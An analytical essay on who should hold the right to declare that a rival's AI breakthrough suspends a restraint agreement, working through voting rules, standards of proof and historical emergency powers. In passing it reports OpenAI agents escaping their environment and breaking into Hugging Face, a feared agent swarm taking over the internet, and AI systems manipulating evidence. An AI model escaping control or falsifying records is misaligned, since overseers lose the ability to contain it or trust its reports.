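# Who decides when a rival's breakthrough suspends an AI restraint agreement

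## What a breakthrough exception is and where AI restraint stands

Several leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) said in 2026 that AI development may soon have to slow so that safety work can keep up. A restraint regime is a set of voluntary or binding commitments by AI developers or states to slow, limit or halt some AI development. It might cap the computing power used to train a single model, or forbid a line of research until the parties agree that it is safe. A breakthrough exception is a provision that lets the parties suspend their restraint because a rival has made, or is about to make, a specified advance. The rival can be another party to the regime or an outsider.

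Anyone drafting a breakthrough exception has to specify which advance counts and who may declare that it has happened. The choice of who declares it affects how often the parties drop their limits unnecessarily and how often they keep them when they should not.

In an invented case, five parties, A to E, have capped the size of AI training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The parties could be states or companies. A tells the others that B is close to automating AI research, meaning that B's systems will soon design and run most of the experiments that lead to their own successors. A wants the cap suspended. B is the named rival, the party whose progress would justify the exception, on A's account. At first, C, D and E know only what A shows them and what B admits.

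If A is right and no declaration comes in time, the result is a missed emergency. But A may be honestly mistaken, or may have wanted to drop the cap for months and be using B's advance as a pretext. A declaration in either case is a false alarm. B may have kept to the agreement throughout, since the cap limits the size of training runs and B could have made its advance with better software and models that the cap allows.

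### Withdrawal, breach and amendment

Because B may have done nothing wrong, A's request is easy to confuse with other ways out of a commitment.

Withdrawal is a party's permanent exit. If A withdrew, the other four would remain under a cap that A no longer observed, and A would usually lose access to any inspections the agreement provides. A suspension temporarily releases the parties from the cap while the agreement stays in force. Reporting duties and inspections can continue, and the cap returns when the suspension ends. This is useful to A because it could keep inspecting B's laboratories when it most fears B.

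A response to a breach rests on something B did. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a material breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. An oversized training run is a past event, and inspectors can look for traces of it in records of chip use. A's claim about B is largely a forecast, so it needs different evidence, and it can be true even if B has kept every promise. If the named rival is outside the agreement, it has made no promise to break.

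Amendment changes the rule itself, by agreement, and requires no emergency. It is the right tool if the cap is no longer set at the right level, for instance because better training methods now get so much out of a small run that the cap restrains nobody. But amendment is slow, and B would normally have a say in it. Parties are therefore tempted to use a loosely worded exception as a faster way to amend the cap, claiming a rival's breakthrough when they are only dissatisfied with the cap in general.

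### Why restraint invites an exception

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no single laboratory can slow down alone. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model in game theory, and a small version shows what an exception is supposed to do. Suppose A and B each choose between holding back and advancing, and each scores the result from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). The scores are invented, and A's comes first.

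| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores one point more by advancing, whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or advances (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both held back. A promise alone does little to change this, because a party that keeps its promise while the other advances gets 0.

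A perfect exception would release A the moment B advances. Advancing would then lead straight to 1 each instead of giving B the 4, so B would do better by holding back for 3. A would no longer risk the 0, which would make it more willing to sign. In practice, A learns of B's advance late and needs time to restart its own work, so B ends up with a payoff between 1 and 4. If the delay leaves B with more than 3, B does better by advancing, and the exception no longer deters it.

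Suspending the agreement at the wrong moment does a different kind of damage. If A can obtain a suspension while B is still holding back, A gets 4 and B gets 0, at least until B reacts, which is the outcome they signed the agreement to prevent. The clause helps restraint only to the extent that somebody can tell these situations apart quickly.

The scores also obscure a disagreement about what a party could lose. A party that holds back while a rival advances may lose position, including markets, military standing and a say in how people use the technology. It may also lose safety, because an AI system that escapes the rival's control will not stay on the rival's premises. Suspending the agreement can recover some position, but it is much less clear whether it recovers any safety.

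The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, holds in the *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. On that premise, releasing A merely adds a second project that could end in disaster, and the sensible response to B's breakthrough is to stop B. Someone who accepts the premise therefore has reason to want a very narrow exception, or none. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that building the technology too fast is reckless, but also that declining to build it either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Someone who fears leaving it to authoritarian powers will want a restrained party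 to be able to respond when one of them pulls ahead.

### Who could hold the right to declare

Even if the five parties agree on the wording of an exception, it has no effect until someone holds the decision right, the recognised authority to declare that the condition is met. There are four main options. Each party could judge alone, so that A's own declaration suffices. Lawyers call this a self-judging clause, and some AI companies have written comparable exceptions into their own safety policies. The parties could instead send representatives to a joint commission, which would examine A's evidence and try to reach a common finding. They could also vote and require a supermajority, such as two thirds or three quarters. Or they could leave the decision to an independent body, such as a panel of experts, a court, or a regulator like those that several bills in the US Congress would create.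 As a first approximation, A will act fastest and with the fewest checks if it decides alone, while each additional person whose agreement it needs makes a false alarm less likely but increases the risk of missing a real emergency. This does not always hold, because five parties with good evidence may move faster than one party that has bad evidence and is afraid of being wrong.

### AI restraint in 2026

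In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading American AI companies began to speak openly about slowing down, but the US government did not go nearly as far.

Anthropic made an early call for restraint on 4 June, in a blog post warning that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), the company wanted a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models (the most capable ones). Because all the leading laboratories would exercise this option together, the proposal is a restraint regime in outline.

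On 28 July employees of the laboratories took up the idea in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories and that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories left open when that would be. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counted 1,224 signatories and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's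 *STATEMENT* (2026) in support. The day after the employees published their statement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, as Axios reported.

Near the start of the statement, the signatories wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A makes almost the same accusation against B, but here the companies' own staff are saying it about the whole industry. "Close to automating AI research" is such a loose condition that the outcome would depend entirely on who applied it. If the five parties had signed in July with that condition, A could have invoked the exception the next morning against nearly any serious competitor, and perhaps against itself.

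By September, AI agents at OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had left their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in response. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of actual restraint in this chronology, but it was one company's decision about its own work. A company that pauses alone needs no exception, because it can resume whenever it chooses.

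Amodei's September essay gave the fullest argument for acting together. His first reason for slowing was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own next generation, which he and others call recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident, which he read as a warning. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He did not propose halting training.

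His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

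Amodei thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His estimate gives a rough measure of the harm from a false alarm, since a needless suspension would lose part of that time. He also expected a coordinated strategy to gain the time without giving up the United States' lead in AI. If a rival threatened that lead, part of his case for pacing would weaken. A breakthrough exception is one way to make an agreement's restraints depend on keeping the lead.

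The government responded on 29 September, when President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. An independent board committee should receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

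The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as the formal adoption of self-regulation, and reported that Amodei signed but told journalists it was only "a start". None of the four layers limits how large a model a company may train or how soon. The Accord is therefore not a restraint regime by the definition above, and a breakthrough exception would have nothing to suspend. It could still be useful to people who want a restraint regime, because an outside evaluator who can see the controls at several companies is the sort of witness that C, D and E lack.

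There was less restraint abroad. By 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A US-China hotline for AI incidents would let one government warn or question the other, which A might well want to do before accusing B of anything, but it would not limit what either side builds.

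None of these steps, from Anthropic's post in June to Trump's refusal at the start of October, produced a binding international agreement to restrain AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement, written for MIRI, that would halt dangerous advances in capability and preserve access to current, safe applications. A second text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has a provision relevant to drafting an exception. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely wait to observe that capability, the draft includes a presumption that AI development counts as an attempt to create superintelligence if the treaty's agency has not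 authorised it and it violates the treaty's limits, whatever its developers say they intended. The presumption spares the parties an argument about motives once a breach is proved. It would not apply to B if B has stayed under the cap, and the other four would still need someone to judge how close B has come.

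## Dividing the decision among several actors

Judging how close B has come is only one of six decisions that a breakthrough exception leaves to somebody. Someone also has to raise the alarm, establish the facts, authorise a response, fix the scope of that response and eventually end it. If a clause provides only that "a party may suspend its obligations if a rival achieves a breakthrough", A will probably claim all six. A slightly longer clause could divide them among the parties and two bodies that work for them:

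> Any party may notify the inspectorate that a developer is close to automating AI research. The inspectorate shall report the facts to all parties within 21 days. Within 7 more days, the expert panel shall decide, based on the report, whether the claim is more likely true than not. If it is, any three of the four parties other than the named rival may suspend the cap. A suspension triples the cap for every party except the named rival. It ends after 90 days, or earlier if the panel finds that the danger has passed.

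### The six decisions

Raising an alarm can be easy, because an alarm alone lifts no limits. The sample clause lets A, C, D or E raise one. The parties could extend the right to B's own employees, who may be the first to notice a breakthrough. The main drawback is that inspectors may waste time on accusations made only to harass a competitor.

Establishing the facts and judging them are different jobs. The inspectorate might find that B's AI agents designed 70% of its experiments last quarter, up from 30% a year earlier. The panel would then have to decide whether 70% counts as "close to automating AI research". C and D could accept the figure and still disagree about whether it meets that standard.

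What the parties ask their experts to judge affects states' willingness to join the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered a council of experts whose approval would be needed to relax a limit on AI. If the council had to predict the overall likelihood of catastrophe, it might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from some of the signatories, or be more cautious than all of them. States would see that as a loss of sovereignty and be less willing to join. Narrower questions would intrude less on their sovereignty, which is a reason to ask the panel only about B's progress and leave the response to the parties.

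Even after a correct finding, the parties must still choose a response. They could demand that B pause or send it more inspectors. Anyone who shares MIRI's view that a second superintelligence project only adds to the danger would want to try those first. The sample clause therefore permits a suspension without requiring one. A needs the support of two of C, D and E to suspend, so none of those three can block a suspension alone.

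The scope of a suspension determines who gains from it, which affects how everyone votes. If the suspension released only A, the others would be helping a competitor pull ahead, and they might refuse even on excellent evidence. Because the sample clause releases all four, each has something to gain from voting yes. The clause also fixes the size of the release in advance, so that nobody can demand a higher cap in exchange for a vote. But a threefold increase may be far too large in one emergency and useless in another, for instance if B's lead comes entirely from better software.

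A is a poor choice to decide when the suspension ends, because it can keep finding reasons to continue. If the suspension has an expiry date, A has to make its case again to extend it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would go further and require a larger majority for each renewal of emergency powers.

### How the wording of the threshold shifts power

The drafters could replace "close to automating AI research" with something inspectors can measure, such as a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a computing threshold, track the production of AI chips and verify one another's compliance. Inspectors in such a regime would already collect most of the figures needed to check this condition. The panel would have almost nothing left to judge, and most of its power would pass to the people who choose the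 number and those who take the measurements. B would also know exactly what number to stay below.

The number would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, B could match the original 10²⁶ run after two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth as many, and the exception would not apply. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold by itself. Someone would have to keep revising the number, and would gain much of the power that the drafters meant to take from the panel.

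A limit on training runs also doesn't cover how B uses the models it already has. According to *The Closing Window*, once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, monitors have to watch the everyday running of models, including their use for AI research, as well as their training. A benchmark result would come closer to measuring capability, but B decides which models to submit and could withhold its best one. Finke expects developers with money at stake to work hard to meet a condition for relaxing limits, whatever the condition was meant to achieve. He adds that others may work just as hard to keep the limits in place after they are no longer necessary.

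A judged condition is harder to evade but also harder to apply consistently. One example is "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which means roughly that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and finds it "plausible" that automated research accounts for much of it. Such wording can cover an advance that nobody foresaw when the parties signed. But to apply it, a panel has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and two honest panels could reach different answers. Whoever chooses that baseline has considerable influence over the result.

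A subjective condition would let A suspend the cap "if a party considers that a rival is close to automating AI research". Trade treaties use a similar phrase, "it considers". The condition depends on A's opinion, and B's actual progress is at most evidence of whether A holds that opinion sincerely. Even if the inspectorate reported that B was years away from automating research, that would not show that A had broken the agreement. The parties could keep the inspectorate and the panel, but those bodies' findings would be little more than advice.

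Finke describes a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. The conditions that best capture the real level of risk are usually the hardest to find unambiguous evidence for. He suggests ranking accuracy first, then preserving sovereignty, then verifiability and then precedent, assuming that states take AI risk about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Most of his discussion concerns limits that rise once AI has become safer, but the same trade-off applies to a rival's breakthrough. Drafters who put accuracy first will tend to choose a condition that someone has to judge, and they should then expect a harder fight over who judges it.

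### How the standard of proof shifts power

The panel also needs to know how sure it has to be. Suppose A's evidence persuades the panel that there is a 60% chance B is close to automating research. B could open its internal records, which would either lower that figure to 10% or raise it to 95%. These percentages are invented, as are those attached to each standard of proof below.

| What the panel sees | "Plausible" (at least 20%) | "More likely than not" (over 50%) | "Nearly certain" (at least 90%) |
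|---|---|---|---|
| B's records stay closed: 60% | Threshold met | Threshold met | Not met |
| B's records clear it: 10% | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| B's records confirm the claim: 95% | Threshold met | Threshold met | Threshold met |

The standard of proof changes the result only if B keeps its records closed. If the panel must be nearly certain, B can defeat a true claim by saying nothing. Under either of the lower standards, an innocent B has a strong reason to let the inspectors in. A low standard can therefore prompt B to disclose evidence, as well as allow the panel to decide with less of it. It also lets A force open a competitor's records with a fairly weak accusation, which is a good reason to let only the inspectorate see them.

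It matters just as much which side has to prove its case. If B had to show with 90% confidence that it was *not* close, it would fail on the same evidence, because the panel sees only a 40% chance of that. Anthropic puts the burden on developers. It recommends that once AI can largely automate research, any developer in the industry should make a strong argument that its systems are safe. It also wants very high standards of evidence at that stage, because AI systems may have produced much of the evidence and might have manipulated it. AI systems might also have manipulated the records B hands over, so the panel should be wary of treating them as conclusive.

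### Keeping the declaration away from those who gain

The sample clause allows A to accuse B but not to rule on the accusation. The general argument for that arrangement has five premises:

1. A declaration gives somebody freedoms or powers that they would otherwise lack.
2. People who stand to gain from a finding reach it more readily, whether they are cynical or honestly read doubtful evidence in their own favour.
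3. The threshold leaves some room for judgement, so this bias can change the result.
4. Someone with less to gain can judge the evidence competently and in time.
5. The false alarms that this prevents do more harm than the emergencies it causes the parties to miss.

If all five premises hold, whoever declares an emergency should not gain powers from it. The first premise is true of any exception worth having, and the claim about bias is hard to deny. A perfectly measurable threshold would remove the room for judgement, but a fixed number goes out of date too quickly to be a safe replacement. The serious disagreement is over whether a judge with less at stake is good enough, and whether avoiding false alarms justifies missing some emergencies.

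The Roman Republic followed this arrangement for about three centuries. *The Roman Dictatorship* (Devereaux 2022) describes a dictator as a special official who dealt with a particular crisis, usually a military one. The Senate advised the two consuls, the Republic's senior magistrates, to appoint a dictator, and a consul could then name anybody except himself. The dictator had near-absolute power, but only over the task he was given. He served until he completed it or for six months, whichever came first, although some historians doubt that the six-month limit was firm. In 494 BC the dictator Manius Valerius, appointed to deal with a military problem, told the Senate that his powers did not extend to settling internal strife and resigned early.

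Devereaux counts roughly 85 of these dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and none of the dictators seized control of the state. Separating the nomination from the office cannot fully explain this record. The other magistrates also stayed in their posts, dictators could not make laws alone, and their soldiers were citizens who had little reason to abolish their own assemblies. The record also doesn't measure how often Rome appointed a dictator it did not need, which is closer to the worry about A.

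Roman consuls also had a reason to deny emergencies, because a consul who named a dictator put someone above himself. In 431 BC the consuls ignored the Senate's advice to name one until the tribunes, who represented the common people, made them give way. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher to appoint a dictator after his own failures in command, and he angrily named his freedman (a former slave). The appointment was valid, but the man had to step down. A declarer who stands to lose from a declaration is biased too, and a panel whose members fear for their budgets or their good relations with B could fail to declare a real emergency.

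Separation also fails if the person who gains can coerce the person who declares. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the Roman dictatorship in 82 BC, after more than a century of disuse. He had just taken Rome with his army, and his troops were killing his opponents when an assembly made him dictator by law, so the assembly was in no position to refuse. C, D and E could vote freely on A's request only if A could not punish them for their answer, for example by cutting off their supply of chips.

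Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, distinguished two modern models of emergency powers. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution provides for these powers. In the legislative model, parliament passes ordinary statutes that temporarily give the executive extra powers. A breakthrough exception written into the agreement follows the neo-Roman model. Under the legislative model, the five parties would write no exception and would vote for a temporary release whenever they saw a need. They would not have to define a breakthrough in advance, but A would have no assurance when it signed that a vote would ever come. Countries vary a good deal in how they combine these elements, and *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* sorts national emergency provisions into six well-defined groups.

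### Schmitt's claim that rules cannot tame the exception

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist, thought that attempts to regulate emergencies by law were bound to fail. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning a suspension of the entire legal order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he reasoned that legal rules can only be applied in broadly normal conditions, and that nobody can foresee what an emergency will look like or what it will take to end it. The law can therefore at best name the person who decides. Since no legal test binds that person, whoever can declare an exception also decides what counts as one. Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and scholars still dispute how far his theory can be separated from his politics.

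Schmitt has a point that whoever applies a condition that requires judgment, such as "close to automating AI research", will partly decide what it means. But if the law can name one person to decide, it can also name several, give each a different part of the decision, and set a date when their powers lapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related objection that legal systems contain rules about who may interpret other rules, so a final decision does not need a sovereign outside the law. It also points out that a Roman dictator was not a sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because he held delegated power for a limited time to defend an existing constitution. Tripling a cap for 90 days while inspections continue is much closer to the Roman case than to suspending a whole legal order.

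Schmitt's claim is more convincing as a description of what states can do. If A is a powerful state with enough chips, it can start a larger training run whatever the panel finds. Finke assumes roughly this about great powers, which in his scenario would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In that case, the panel's decision would determine whether A was using the agreement or breaking it, and how the others should treat A afterwards.

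Some people would accept that and leave out the exception. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* contrasts legalists, who want the law to constrain emergency powers, with extralegalists, who argue that the state must meet a serious crisis outside the law. An extralegalist could tell A to break the cap openly if it must and answer for it later. This gives A a reason to act only when it is very sure, but the other parties could not easily tell an honest emergency from the collapse of the agreement.

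### When the threatened party knows most

A could object that it is being asked to wait for people who know less than it does and will suffer less if they are wrong. Its best evidence might come from a source inside B whom it cannot safely expose. If B pulls ahead, A may lose its markets or its security while E loses very little. People who would not benefit from a suspension are often also unaffected by a missed emergency, so they may be slow to decide.

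The part about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because B usually knows far more about its own progress than A does. Good inspectors with access to B could learn things that A's source never sees. A can also give its evidence to the inspectors in confidence. If A will not show the evidence even to them, the panel cannot tell a real secret from a pretext.

Because A bears the loss, it has a strong claim to a quick answer. The sample clause takes up to 28 days to reach a vote. In the case Finke examines, a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build the facilities for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, which is the notice period he recommends for withdrawal, so A has time to wait 28 days. The wait is much riskier if B needs only better software. Finke puts the current American lead over China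 at about seven months, and 28 days is roughly an eighth of that.

The objection is strongest when a rival can advance without building anything. Even then, it is a better argument for shorter deadlines than for letting A rule on its own accusation. The parties could also let A assemble the chips and staff for a larger training run while the panel deliberates, as long as A does not start the run.

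## Weighing false alarms against missed emergencies

Shorter deadlines would oblige the panel and the parties to decide on less evidence, so the drafters need to know how much evidence is enough. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a needless suspension and M the cost of a missed emergency, and suppose the evidence puts the probability of a real breakthrough at p. Suspending has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the suspension is needless with probability 1 − p. Keeping the cap has an expected cost of p × M. Suspension is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

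p > F / (F + M)

If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless suspension, the bar for suspending is a 10% probability that the emergency is real. If it is four times as bad, the bar is 20%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to measure how bad either mistake is on its own.

Every standard of proof therefore implies a judgment about how bad a missed emergency is relative to a false alarm. A standard of "plausible", taken to mean 20% likely, suits parties who think a missed emergency is four times as bad. Under the sample clause, A's claim must be more likely true than not, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A 90% requirement makes sense only if a needless suspension is nine times worse than a missed emergency, or if the drafters expect A to inflate its evidence and want to discount it. Anyone who calls a missed emergency catastrophic but demands near certainty should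 be able to say which of these reasons applies.

### What belongs in each cost

F includes the safety work the parties lose while they race and the risk that they never restore the cap. If the agreement was meant to provide the extra year or two for alignment work that Amodei hoped for, one needless 90-day suspension could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

M is easier to overstate. It covers only the harm that a timely suspension would have prevented, which may be a small part of the harm from B's breakthrough. Suppose the breakthrough does 1,000 points of harm to the other parties, a timely suspension would have prevented 100 of those, and a needless suspension does 50 points of harm. The right threshold is 50/150, or 33%. Using the full 1,000 as M would give about 5% and lead to suspending far too readily. On MIRI's premise that a second superintelligence project only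 adds to the danger, a suspension prevents no harm, so M is zero or negative and no evidence about B could justify lifting the cap.

The ratio of M to F may also differ between parties. If M is nine times F for A but equal to F for E, and the evidence points to a 30% chance of a breakthrough, A should vote to suspend and E should vote against. They disagree even though both are honest and read the evidence correctly. To isolate the effect of the voting rule, the calculations below give all five parties the same F and M.

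### Five parties and five voting rules

Suppose each party examines B's progress separately. If the breakthrough is real, each has an 80% chance of detecting it. If it is not, each has a 10% chance of wrongly seeing one. B counts as an ordinary voter, which is a generous simplification. When each of n parties votes yes with probability q, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them do:

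P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j parties out of n. For a false alarm under a three-of-five rule, q is 0.1. There are ten ways for exactly three parties to be wrong, each with probability 0.1³ × 0.9², for a total of 0.81%. Adding the much smaller chances that four or five are wrong gives 0.86%. For detection, q is 0.8, and the same calculation gives 94%.

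The last column of the table shows how often a declaration is right. Calculating it requires one more assumption, that there is a 5% chance of a real breakthrough before anyone has looked at the evidence.

| Votes needed | False alarm if there is no breakthrough | Detection if there is one | Share of declarations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 99.97% | 11% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 99.3% | 39% |
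| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% | 85% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 74% | 98.8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% | 99.9% |

If the parties held such a review every quarter for five years, they could expect one real breakthrough and, under the any-one rule, nearly eight false alarms. The three-of-five rule would produce about one false alarm every 30 years, but it would have a 6% chance of missing a real breakthrough. Requiring unanimity would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would miss two out of three real breakthroughs.

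### When one voice is enough

If M is nine times F, acting on a declaration is worthwhile when its chance of being right is above 10%. Declarations under the any-one rule are right 11% of the time, so obeying every one is better than having no exception. If M is only four times F, the threshold rises to 20%, and the parties would do better with no exception than with the any-one rule. The next table sets F at 100 points and shows the average loss from mistakes per review.

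| Votes needed | M = 4F | M = 9F | M = 100F | M = 2,000F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 39 | 39 | 39 | 42 |
| Two of five | 8 | 8 | 11 | 75 |
| Three of five | 2 | 3 | 30 | 580 |
| Four of five | 5 | 12 | 131 | 2,627 |
| All five | 13 | 30 | 336 | 6,723 |
| No exception | 20 | 45 | 500 | 10,000 |

Three of five has the lowest expected loss when M is four or nine times F, and remains best until M reaches about 27 times F. Two of five is best from there until a missed emergency does about 970 times as much harm as a needless suspension, and above that the any-one rule is best. The 11% figure doesn't show this because it is an average over all declarations, including those in which several parties agree. When exactly one party sees a breakthrough and four good observers do not, the chance that it is real is only 0.1%. That is the relevant figure for a drafter choosing between one vote and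 two, because the two rules differ only in those cases.

A ratio of M to F near 1,000 is hard to defend unless the missed emergency is close to an existential catastrophe that a suspension would have averted. But the any-one rule is easier to defend when breakthroughs are hard to detect. Suppose each party has only a 30% chance of detecting a real breakthrough and a 1% chance of wrongly reporting one. A lone alarm is then right 28% of the time, because the silence of the other four is only weak evidence against it. The any-one rule catches 83% of real breakthroughs, compared with 47% for a two-of-five rule, and it is the best rule once M exceeds about two and a half times F. These assumptions roughly fit A's position when its evidence comes from a secret source inside B. However, the argument depends on A having a false-alarm rate of only 1%, which is unsafe to assume of a party that wants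 the cap gone and may be lying.

### Firms, bureaux and committees

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same choice in organisations that have to accept good projects and reject bad ones. In a polyarchy, such as a market with two firms, a project goes ahead if either firm accepts it. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from a higher one. The polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones. It does better than the hierarchy when the initial mix of projects is good, and worse when the mix is poor. An any-one rule is a polyarchy, and a rule that all must agree has the same pattern of errors as a hierarchy.

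Drafters can easily create a hierarchy without noticing. Under the sample clause, the expert panel must make a finding, and then three of the four parties other than B must vote in favor. With the 80% and 10% figures, those four parties voting alone would detect 82% of real breakthroughs. If a panel with the same accuracy, working from separate evidence, has to approve first, detection falls to 66%. Much of that loss disappears if the parties accept the panel's finding about B and vote only on how to respond. The clause should require this, because a party that dislikes the finding will be tempted to argue the facts again.

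Committees fall between the extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the binomial formula to calculate how many votes a committee should require. The number rises as the mix of projects gets worse, so the five parties should require more votes for a declaration when real breakthroughs are rarer. If judges hardly ever approve bad projects but often reject good ones, a single approval should be enough, as in the example with the 30% and 1% figures.

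They also found that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the requirement should grow by less than the number of members does. If the agreement grows from five parties to nine, with M still at nine times F, the best rule goes from three votes to only four. A two-thirds clause would require six of the nine. It would miss 9% of real breakthroughs instead of 0.3%, and its mistakes would do about four times as much harm on average. Drafters who expect new members should state how the number of votes changes with membership, and test any fixed fraction at several sizes.

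The model assumes that judges share the same objective and report only yes or no, so a party that is almost certain counts the same as one that is barely persuaded. Sah and Stiglitz also leave delay out of most of their analysis, but they note that sequential decisions can take longer and that a hierarchy tends to be the slowest of the three arrangements.

### When the parties share their intelligence

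The figures in the five-party table also hold only if the parties' mistakes are independent. But A might brief C, D and E from one intercepted message, or all five might rely on the same commercial evaluator. If they all adopt the view of a single source, every voting rule has that source's 80% detection rate and 10% false alarm rate, so requiring more votes makes no difference.

A mixture is more realistic. Suppose that all five parties follow one source in half of the reviews and judge independently in the other half. Under the three-of-five rule, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.9% to 5.4%, and the share of declarations that are right falls from 85% to 46%. Unanimity loses its main advantage, because its false-alarm rate rises from 0.001% to 5%. The any-one rule now misses one real breakthrough in ten, up from about one in 3,000, because all five parties miss a breakthrough when their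 shared source does.

A unanimous vote can now be weaker evidence than a divided one. If exactly four of the five parties see a breakthrough, they cannot all have followed one source, and the chance that the breakthrough is real is 98%. If all five see it, the chance is 37%, because the most likely explanation is a single mistaken source. A rule in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, bars a court from convicting a defendant when the judges are unanimous, and seems to reflect a similar suspicion. *When Consensus Acquits* interprets this and other features of the procedure, including the order in which judges vote, as ways to reach a verdict when the court may not be free. Copying the rule would be a mistake for the five parties, since the strongest possible evidence would then block a suspension. Requiring every party to tell the inspectorate where its information came from would deal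 with the problem more directly, since five votes that rest on one intercepted message should count as one piece of evidence.

### When voters think about each other

So far each party has voted for whatever its own evidence suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who also consider when their votes matter. Under a unanimity rule, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts can therefore reason that if their vote matters, everyone else has seen signs of guilt, and so vote to convict too. If several jurors reason this way, they can convict someone whom most of them believed innocent on their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity may make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

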